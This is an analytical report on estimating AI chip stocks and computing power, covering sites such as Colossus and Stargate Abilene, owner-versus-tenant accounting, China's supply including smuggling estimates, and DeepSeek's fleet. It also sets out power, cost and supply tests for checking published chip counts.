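The estimated total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The upper bound is almost four times the lower, a far wider range than the uncertainty about power alone would produce. The comparison with Colossus 2 still holds, because even 141,000 H100e would have been only 13 percent of the American site's 1.1 million at the time of publication.

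Epoch AI estimates that a fifth AI building will open in early 2028. It can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators of Huawei's Ascend 950 series, and Epoch AI again assumes that 76 percent of the space will be in use. The building would add 135 megawatts to the site's 216, an increase of more than 60 percent, but only about 37,000 H100e to the 104,000 expected from the other four buildings, an increase of 36 percent. Epoch AI expects the new building to use the 950DT, which has a lower peak 8-bit speed than the 910C. Scaling up the site's computing power in proportion to its electricity would therefore overestimate the new building's computing power by about three-quarters.

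## Whose chips a total includes: owners, tenants and countries

Several organizations can truthfully include the same chips in their totals. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, and OpenAI rents it. OpenAI has no known stake in the site, according to Epoch AI.

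Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 100,000 Blackwells installed in September 2025. Nvidia could count them as sold, Oracle as part of its fleet, OpenAI as part of its computing capacity, and the United States as part of its national total. Each of these totals could be correct, but adding Oracle's to OpenAI's would count the same 100,000 chips twice.

| Role | Question | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
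| Owner | Who bought the chips? | Oracle |
| Operator | Who runs the machines? | Oracle |
| Tenant, or user | Whose work do the chips do? | OpenAI |
| Host country | Where are the chips? | United States |

Until May 2026, xAI (now SpaceXAI) filled all of the first three roles at the Colossus sites. Anthropic then rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but its own AI developer could use only about 1.1 million of them. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from October, probably Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, although it already owns more AI computing power than any other company. The start-up Reflection AI also rents some of SpaceX's chips, so SpaceX's total covers chips that four companies use.

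Some chips are rented out twice. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents capacity from "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, and rents it on to its own customers. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, earned 72 percent of its 2025 revenue from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft. The same chip can appear in CoreWeave's fleet, in Microsoft's cloud capacity and in the total of whichever company rents it from Microsoft.

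In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that its ownership data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". The error had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent.

### One stock, divided two ways

Epoch AI's ownership dataset divides all the chips sold, about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, among the companies that own them. It counts rented chips under the cloud company. Epoch's dataset of users estimates the computing power available to five American AI developers on the same date, whoever owned it.

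| Company | Owned, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Used by its AI developer (million H100e) | 90 percent range for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | about 5.0 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | none: it rents its chips out | – |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
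| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |

The figures for use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together used nearly 3 million H100e but do not appear in the list of owners. Google owned almost three times as much computing power as OpenAI used, but its AI lab may have had less available than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's computing power.

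The two datasets also count chips at different stages. Ownership figures mostly start from sales, while usage figures cover only running chips. The five developers' 6.1 million H100e is 31 percent of the 20 million sold. The fairer comparison is with the 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates were running at the time, which gives 38 percent.

Ownership is loosely defined in these totals. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI credits all of it to xAI. Epoch AI also assumed that Google owned every TPU sold through 2025. That assumption no longer holds, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20 percent of the year's expected TPU output.

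### Estimating what a tenant uses

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published its capacity over several years. It reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100e by assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and got 1.64 million. The two methods use different inputs, so their agreement gives the estimate some support.

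The figure for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence, an internal memo from its rival OpenAI that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain the difference, as could an error in the memo.

For Google DeepMind the difficulty is dividing up the parent company's chips. The calculation has three steps:

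- Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, and about 69 percent of that was running, which leaves 3.42 million.
- Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other half.
- DeepMind's share is therefore 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 46 percent, or 1.58 million H100e.

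Epoch AI acknowledges that the 35 and 57 percent figures are largely guesses. Google's other uses include advertising, search and translation, which cannot be cleanly separated from DeepMind's work.

The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how they treat the computing that cloud companies do on their own chips when they sell access to the developers' models. Anthropic pays for this computing and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total. OpenAI did not pay for the computing when Microsoft sold its models, so OpenAI's total probably leaves it out.

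The choice changes the size of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. In the published totals, OpenAI had 1.5 times Anthropic's computing power. Removing the roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total that served cloud companies' customers raises the ratio to 1.6. Adding Microsoft's share to OpenAI's total, at the high estimate of 25 percent, raises it to 1.8.

### Why Nvidia's largest customers are often server makers

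Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them. These are mostly direct customers, which take delivery from Nvidia, and many of them assemble servers for other companies. Dell, Supermicro and Taiwan's Foxconn all buy in large volumes. Nvidia estimates the purchases of indirect customers, the companies that end up with the hardware, from order information, product specifications and its own sales data.

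Around 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data center revenue from those customers was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe. Using the geographic breakdown to count chips by country would therefore assign Taiwan hardware that mostly belongs to companies elsewhere.

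A direct customer with 15 percent of sales could therefore be a server maker that supplies several cloud companies, and a cloud company with the same share might not appear in the figures because it buys through three server makers. This is why Epoch AI finds the anonymous customer figures of little help and starts instead from Nvidia's remarks to investors about the share of data center revenue that comes from large cloud companies.

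The group of buyers in those remarks has also changed. For much of 2025 Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, brought in about 50 percent. For the quarter ending in January 2026 it said that "hyperscalers" brought in slightly over 50 percent, and its finance chief said this meant the top five, which adds Meta. The percentages are similar but the later one covers an extra company, so the large buyers' share had fallen on a like-for-like basis.

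Epoch AI divides the revenue between companies using estimates by Bloomberg analysts and Omdia. Omdia estimates that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. In January 2024, Meta announced that it planned to buy 340,000 that year, about 50% more than Omdia's figure, but it never confirmed whether it did.

| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
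|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI adjusted the 2025 column itself because it had no newer analyst estimates. It raised Meta's share because a constant 11 percent would have meant that Nvidia was getting a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while AI was making that spending grow quickly. It raised Oracle's share because Oracle's capital spending roughly tripled. The resulting shares are plausible, but Epoch AI set them to fit several loose constraints.

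Large buyers also get more chips for their money. If they make up a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, then

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50 percent and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, they get about 3 to 6 percent more chips than their revenue share implies, a small correction compared with the uncertainty in the shares. Epoch AI does not name the owners of roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power, who are probably mostly neoclouds.

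### China's total, source by source

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's ownership figures. Those figures covered chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels and chips made by Huawei. At first they left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added as a separate category on 30 April 2026, and they still leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

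ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate includes all of these, and arrives at 2.8 million H100e, or about 14 percent of the world's 20 million.

| Source of chips | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| **Subtotal without remote access** | **1,819,000** | |
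| Used remotely, outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2,845,000** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The legal imports come to nearly 2 million chips, three-quarters of them H20s. That is five times the number of smuggled chips, which is about 378,000. But the smuggled chips are much faster, so the two categories have almost the same computing power.

Huawei's two main Ascend chips account for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e made by Chinese companies. The other nine makers in the estimate, led by Alibaba's chip division T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, have sold nearly as many chips as Huawei, but those chips provide less than a third as much computing power. ChinaTalk considers the estimate for Chinese-made chips more certain than those for smuggling or remote access, although it is unsure whether the chips reach their rated speeds.

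Without the chips abroad, China's total falls by more than a third, to 1.8 million H100e, or about 9 percent of the world total. Those chips should be included in an estimate of what Chinese developers can train and run, but not in an estimate of what China would still have if other countries cut off access.

The largest item abroad is a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance have in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI counts a cloud company's chips as belonging to that company, so a list of American owners includes Oracle's. A list by host country would put them in Malaysia, and ChinaTalk counts them for China. Pilz and colleagues base their country figures on location, and they likewise note that many of the systems in their data are open to remote users anywhere. Subtracting China's 2.8 million from the world's 20 million and calling the remainder American therefore applies one rule to China and another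 to the United States.

The figure for remote access is also the weakest part of the total. ChinaTalk estimated it by simulating known projects, including clusters that Tencent and Alibaba have built in Southeast Asia, and then applying a multiplier for undiscovered access. It asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

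ChinaTalk adds that the network delay between China and foreign sites probably makes this capacity useless for large training runs. A reader commented that delay is unlikely to be the obstacle, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad matter more. The reader seems to be right about training inside one cluster, because the chips there exchange results with each other and a developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and data. Delay would matter if a developer tried to combine clusters in different countries into one run.

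The range of 1.8 to 4.8 million comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends separately. The true total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. Some errors are probably related, since strict enforcement would reduce smuggling and push buyers toward renting, but this would narrow the range further.

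### How wide the smuggling estimates are

ChinaTalk's smuggling figure starts from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The estimate had a median of 140,000 chips and a 90 percent range from about 17,500 to 780,000. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives the same result as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips.

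The underlying evidence is patchy. The study's researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. According to CNAS (2025), listings that mentioned stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. This implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called the data "likely unreliable". Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and two sellers may advertise the same chips.

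Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips diverted to China in two ways. The export-side estimate starts with the cases in indictments and news investigations, which total about 282,000 H100e, and scales them up to account for undetected cases. The Chinese-side estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. The median through 2025 is about 530,000 H100e for the export side and about 700,000 for the Chinese side. The combined estimate is 660,000.

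| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The table follows Epoch AI's recalculation, which puts the CNAS median slightly below 140,000. It also shows a small error in the Chinese total. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e, but CNAS had assumed about a third of them were slower A100s, so together the chips equal only 103,000 H100e.

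Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000 H100e in the allegations. In one, American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia could find the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or elsewhere.

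The share of smuggling that comes to light matters even more. Epoch AI assumes it is between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by those limits gives 2.8 million and 350,000 H100e, before any discount for false allegations.

New evidence can also change an estimate quickly. The news about Supermicro raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

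The three estimates are related, so their close medians are less reassuring than they look. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and adapted CNAS's method for 2025, and Epoch AI took its range of sellers and volumes for the Chinese side largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three would be wrong in the same direction.

### How much the agreement proves

ChinaTalk published a companion demand-side estimate by Nick Corvino of how much computing power China would need to train its AI models and run them for users. The two writers worked separately, compared results only after finishing, and both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk says this suggests they may be on the right track.

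Because the two estimates were made separately, their agreement is evidence against a very large error in either one, such as an overlooked channel that doubles the supply, but it is only weak evidence for the exact number. If both estimates had the supply side's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million and their errors were independent, they would fall within 5 percent of each other by chance about one time in ten. Combining them would narrow the range only to about 2.0 to 4.0 million.

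The two estimates also match a little too closely, given that they measure different things. The supply estimate includes chips awaiting installation, chips that have burned out, and chips doing work other than running the country's language models, such as choosing videos for users. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of what was running worldwide. If Chinese companies use their chips for a similar mix of work, demand from AI models should be well below supply. The match may mean that the demand estimate is too high or the supply estimate too low.

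ChinaTalk's subtotal of 1.8 million without remote access also agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100e would be "roughly a third" of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. This is even weaker confirmation, because 64 percent of ChinaTalk's subtotal consists of legal imports and Huawei figures taken from Epoch AI's data.

### The official figure

The Chinese government publishes its own total. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, cites a National Data Administration report for a figure of 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The size of the total limits which number formats it could be measured in.

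| If the figure is in | One H100 does (petaflops) | 1.59 million petaflops equals |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1.98 | 0.8 million H100s |
| 16-bit operations | 0.99 | 1.6 million H100s |
| 32-bit operations | 0.067 | 24 million H100s |

At 32 bits, the total would exceed the computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide by then, which is impossible. At 8 bits, it would be well below the roughly 1.2 million H100e that China had acquired through legal channels and its own production. That could be true only if a third of those chips were not running and the total included no smuggled chips. The 16-bit reading fits best. It gives 1.6 million H100e, or 88 percent of ChinaTalk's subtotal without remote access, and chips awaiting installation could account for the difference. IDC also measures China's AI capacity at 16 bits.

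This makes the official figure a useful check on the level of China's total, but a less useful one on its growth. On 28 August 2025 the head of the National Data Administration, Liu Liehong, gave the total as 780,000 petaflops, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). That is double the official total from four months earlier.

At 16 bits the increase is about 820,000 H100e. Huawei's entire 2025 output of Ascends was about 530,000, and ChinaTalk estimates smuggling for the whole year at 312,000. New chips could hardly have produced that increase between September and December. The August figure may have described an earlier date, owners may have switched on chips bought long before, or the authorities may have started counting sites they had previously missed.

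Other official numbers are much smaller because they cover less. In late December 2025, Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reported on a national data conference for the state news agency Xinhua. The country's new monitoring system could observe 857,000 petaflops and assign work to 96,000, which are 54 and 6 percent of the 1.59 million. The system may also include ordinary computing, which would make its share of AI capacity lower still. Quoting the 96,000 as China's total would understate it by a factor of 17.

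The official figure also helps test a more extreme claim, that China's computing power is 6,000 times higher than estimated. Multiplying ChinaTalk's estimate by 6,000 gives 17 billion H100e, more than 800 times the world's stock. Taking the official total of 1.59 million petaflops as the true one doesn't support the claim either, because the estimate would then have to be 265 petaflops, which about 270 H100s could supply at 16 bits. Only a list that misses nearly all of China's AI hardware could give a number that small, such as the TOP500, to which Chinese owners no longer submit.

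## Checking a headline figure before relying on it

Anyone can check a published chip count with public documents and a calculator. The check seldom produces a corrected number; more often it shows that the figure describes something other than what the headline claims, or that it cannot have been true on the stated date. It helps to confirm the unit and date before calculating, because a calculation based on the wrong one is wasted.

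1. Find the first statement of the figure, because later reports add or drop qualifiers. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that xAI had started training in Memphis and described the cluster as having 100,000 H100s. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* made this "up to" 100,000, while other outlets wrote that xAI was training on all of them.
2. Settle the unit, status, date, place and owner. If the speaker left one out, keep each reading open until something rules it out, as the small print did for Huang's 6 million Blackwells.
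3. Trace repeated reports back to their origin. Ten articles that cite one estimate are one piece of evidence.
4. Test the figure against power, money and supply.
5. Report a range and say what it rests on. Epoch AI had to cut its Trainium2 count from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, and because it had published its working, readers could see which assumption had failed.

### The three tests

The power test compares the electricity the chips would need with the electricity at the site:

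power needed = chips × rated power per chip × 1.74 × peak PUE

A claimed number of chips can be checked against the power available at the site. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to include other computing equipment, which brings the IT power to about 122 megawatts. Total facility power is then 146 megawatts at a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, or 171 megawatts at 1.4. A site with 50 megawatts could store these chips but not run them all, so the test applies only to claims about operational chips.

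The same formula can help identify which unit a count uses. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) lists the first Colossus at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s, about 30,000 "GB200 NVL72" and about 300 megawatts. The H100s and H200s need 244 megawatts of IT power. Counting the 30,000 as packages adds 63 megawatts, for a total of 306, while counting them as superchips adds 125, for a total of 369. Packages fit the reported 300 megawatts much better, provided that figure is IT power.

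The money test compares the cost of the hardware with what the buyer could have spent:

hardware cost = chips × price per chip × server markup

At Epoch AI's 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion. Complete servers would cost about 38 percent more, or $3.5 billion to $4.4 billion. xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024, enough to buy the servers but with little left for other purposes.

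Epoch AI also estimates cost from power. It assumes $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction per gigawatt of IT power, whatever the chip. For 122 megawatts, that gives $3.2 billion of computing hardware, a little under the estimate from chip prices. A cost estimated this way can't be used to check the power figure. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's figures of $18 billion and 691 megawatts for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Dividing one by the other gives a sensible cost per megawatt, but only because Epoch AI calculated the dollars from the megawatts.

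The supply test compares the claim with the maker's output:

share of output = chips claimed ÷ chips the maker sold in the period

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024. A large buyer could get 100,000 chips, or 15 percent of that quarter's sales, but no single buyer could expect to get one million, which would be all of Nvidia's Hopper output for more than four months.

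A figure that passes all three tests is possible but may still be false. If a figure fails any test, either it is wrong or the tester has misread its unit or status.

### Colossus: 100,000 chips and 8 megawatts

When Musk made his first announcement, on 22 July 2024, the site was drawing about 8 megawatts from the grid, enough to run about 5,000 H100s by the formula above. Dylan Patel later estimated about 32,000 after including generators he had found in satellite images, which brought the total to 43 megawatts. His figure is partly based on how the chips are networked. He wrote that the power was enough for one "32k island", a block of 32,000 networked chips, if xAI limited the chips' consumption. At full power, the site could run 25,000 to 29,000.

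Doug McGowen, head of the city utility Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), told the city council that a nearby substation would reach 50 megawatts by 1 August at a cost of $760,000, according to the television station WREG. MLGW later said it began supplying 50 megawatts at the start of August. xAI wanted 150 megawatts, and requests above 100 needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW. *Memphis Coalition Comments to TVA re Request to Serve xAI* (2024), a July filing by local opponents, describes the request as still pending and gives the end of the year as xAI's target. The TVA's board approved the request on 7 November (CleanTechnica, 2024).

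Adding the capacities of the two substations would have overstated the power supply to xAI's site. WREG described a new 150-megawatt substation in addition to the old 50-megawatt one, which suggests a total of 200 megawatts. But MLGW's 2024 fact sheet shows that xAI was requesting another 100 megawatts, for a total of 150. According to MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025), by May 2025 the site was drawing 142 megawatts from the new substation and 8 from the old one.

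Gas turbines supplied the rest of the site's power, and a check of permit files would have missed all of them. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (August 2024) reported, citing the county health department, that the turbines had no air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, had asked the county for its records on the site, and a county attorney replied on 1 August that the county had no applications for construction or operating permits.

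Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024), in *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, counted at least 18 turbines in late August with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts. Their letter to the health department, on behalf of Memphis community and environmental groups, shows how to handle evidence of unequal quality. Four turbines were a 16-megawatt model that a photographer could identify from the property line, and the manufacturer's data sheet confirms the rating. The other 14 "reportedly" had 2.5 megawatts each. In a footnote, they trace that rating through a news article to an X user who had looked at satellite images and had no connection with xAI.

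The article was the Tom's Hardware report on Patel's posts, so 64 of the 99 megawatts came from direct observation and 35 from Patel's identification of the machines. The count of 14 is better supported because the law center checked it against its own satellite images. A reader who took the letter as confirmation of Patel's 35 megawatts would have counted his estimate twice.

With these figures, the power test gives very different results for different dates. The table uses 1,460 to 1,700 watts per H100, a range that covers both values of peak PUE, and assumes that every turbine runs at its full rating.

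| Date | Grid (megawatts) | Turbines (megawatts) | H100s on grid power alone | H100s on grid and turbines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | 8 | 35 | about 5,000 | 25,000–29,000 |
| Late August 2024 | 50 | 99 | 29,000–34,000 | 87,000–102,000 |
| Spring 2025 | 150 | 422 | 88,000–103,000 | 335,000–391,000 |

The 422-megawatt figure comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, which counted 35 turbines.

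The site therefore could not have been running 100,000 chips in July. Fortune (2024) reproduced Musk's 2 September post saying that xAI had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online. By then the power test could no longer rule out the claim, but it couldn't confirm it either, because turbines seldom all run at full rating. Two people with knowledge of the chip order and the site's power told The Information, a technology news site, that fewer than half the chips were in operation, because of limits on power or networking. Musk's claim that the cluster was "online" didn't specify how many chips were running.

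Later that month Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* reported that xAI had now run all 100,000 chips at the same time. Semafor cited unnamed people with knowledge of the site, and Musk did not respond to its questions. The power available at the site makes the report believable. The report also gives some support to The Information's story, since running all the chips together would hardly have been a milestone in late September if xAI had already done it on 2 September.

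It is less clear whether the 100,000 chips formed one cluster. Musk described a single network. Lockwood's notes, which cite a source for most details, list four halls of 25,000 GPUs and mention rumors that the halls were not designed to run as a single system. He estimates that the whole machine would reach about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the TOP500 test. A published result near that number would have shown that the chips could run as one system, but Colossus never appeared on the list.

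A careful writer in early September 2024 would have reported that xAI said it had a 100,000-chip cluster online, that the visible power supply could run at most about that many chips, and that people familiar with the site put the number running below 50,000. The July claim should have been corrected more firmly, to about 30,000.

xAI's next claim failed by a wider margin. In December 2024 its representative announced an expansion to at least one million GPUs and described the work as already under way. One million H100s would need 1,500 to 1,700 megawatts, ten times what the TVA had approved. McGowen told the city council in January that "people can announce many things", according to Fortune (2025), and called the expansion a physics problem. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) lists a second request for 150 megawatts, still awaiting the TVA's decision, and an agreement that xAI must cut its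 use of grid power when demand is high. LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024) reports that the TVA had set a similar condition for the first 150. Even approved grid power is therefore not available at every hour, and a site that counts on it needs generators or batteries as well.

The permits came last, as the county issued one for the turbines only in July 2025 (Wittenberg, 2025, *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*). They would have given a good picture of Colossus only a year after the argument about it.

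### DeepSeek: 2,048 chips and 50,000

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a technical paper on its V3 model that listed the training hardware as 2,048 H800s and the cost as $5.576 million. A month later Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of American export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" on X. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* described most such suspicions as speculation and found no evidence that DeepSeek had obtained smuggled H100s.

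Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) published the best-known estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* at the end of January. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, which they said was "not the same as 50,000 H100". Hopper also includes the H800 and the H20, Nvidia's versions for China. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang may have confused the Hopper generation with the H100 model, and gives the full breakdown. The table calculates H100-equivalents using the earlier conversions for each chip.

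| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| **All Hoppers** | **50,000** | **24,500** |
| A100 (older generation) | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| **Total** | **60,000** | **27,700** |

The mixed fleet has half the computing power that Wang's version implies. The legal difference is larger, because the United States had never allowed sales of the H100 to China, whereas the H800 was legal until October 2023 and the H20 was legal at the time. If DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, it would have had to acquire all of them in breach of the export controls, but Patel and colleagues estimate that only a fifth of its Hoppers are H100s.

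Even the better estimate leaves the chips' status and ownership unclear. Patel and colleagues write of "access" to the chips, which they say DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The two companies use them for trading and research as well as for training and running models, and keep them in several places. Patel and colleagues also mention orders for many more H20s, so some of the H20s in the later breakdown may not have arrived by then.

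DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips and SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 can both be true, because the first counts the chips DeepSeek used for one training run and the second counts all the chips that DeepSeek and its parent could use. DeepSeek's paper says that its cost figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, as heise online notes. Patel and colleagues say that every AI lab owns many more GPUs than it commits to a single run.

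The cost figures for DeepSeek also measure different things. DeepSeek reached $5.576 million by pricing 2.788 million chip-hours at a rental rate of $2 each. Buying 2,048 H800s at the 2023 price of an H100, about $30,700, would have cost $63 million. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion in total. Thubron (2025) compares the $5.576 million with the $1.6 billion in his headline, *DeepSeek's AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*, although the first is the rent for a single job and the second is the cost of all DeepSeek's servers.

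DeepSeek's smaller number can be tested by the amount of work involved. A common approximation for a language model is

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip would have averaged 327 trillion operations per second, or 33 percent of an H800's peak at 16 bits and 17 percent at 8 bits. Developers reach such rates, so 2,048 chips running for about 57 days could have trained V3 without a hidden cluster.

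Tech Buzz China applied the same formula to the Chinese company Meituan's 2026 claim that it had trained its LongCat model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Training took about 10²⁵ operations. If the chips reached 30 percent of their peak speed while running, and lost time to failures and restarts, 50,000 of them would have needed about 33 days. Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 and points to the older 910B or a similar chip. The claim is feasible, but Meituan did not publish the length of the run, so outsiders cannot use the formula to confirm the number of chips.

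The larger DeepSeek figure, 50,000 chips, is harder to test. Tech Buzz China notes that a final run may account for a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model. At a fifth, V3's whole development would have taken about 14 million chip-hours, or 1,600 chips working for a year. That is far below 50,000, but High-Flyer and DeepSeek had plenty of other work for the chips, including trading, other models and serving users, so the calculation neither supports nor contradicts the estimate.

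Patel and colleagues are confident only that the GPU purchases came to more than $500 million, which would buy 16,000 to 20,000 H100s. Their $1.6 billion estimate fits the mixed fleet better than Wang's 50,000 H100s, which would cost $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion in servers. But the chip count and the cost come from the same analysts, so the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence.

The mixed fleet passes the supply test. Nvidia had made over a million H20s in the nine months before the estimate, so DeepSeek's share would be 3 percent. Its 10,000 H800s would be 9 percent of those that ChinaTalk counts in China. Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s would be more than a third of CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. That would be a large share for one company of about 150 employees, though the CNAS range is wide enough to allow it.

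The 50,000-chip figure in most articles comes from SemiAnalysis. Thubron and heise online both cite it, and other sites carry copies of Thubron's article. DeepSeek has not published a fleet total, so a fair summary would be "at least 2,048 Nvidia chips, according to DeepSeek, and about 50,000 Hoppers of mixed types, according to one research firm".

A transcript leaked in July 2026 from a session in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. In it he reportedly says that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs. Bloomberg reported that Liang was unhappy about the leak and that DeepSeek then paused its next fundraising round, which makes the transcript more likely to be genuine.

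His four-to-one conversion is reasonable. Sixteen thousand 910Cs come to about 12,500 H100e and the same number of 950s to about 8,000, while 4,000 Blackwells come to about 10,000. Tech Buzz China judges the ratio fair for running models, but estimates that for training, one of Nvidia's GB300s matches eight to ten Huawei chips. It also checked the size of the fleet against DeepSeek's revenue and prices, which imply that its paid services process 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens a day. Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 chips could process 3 trillion to 5 trillion a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model and 11 trillion to 17 trillion with mostly the smaller one.

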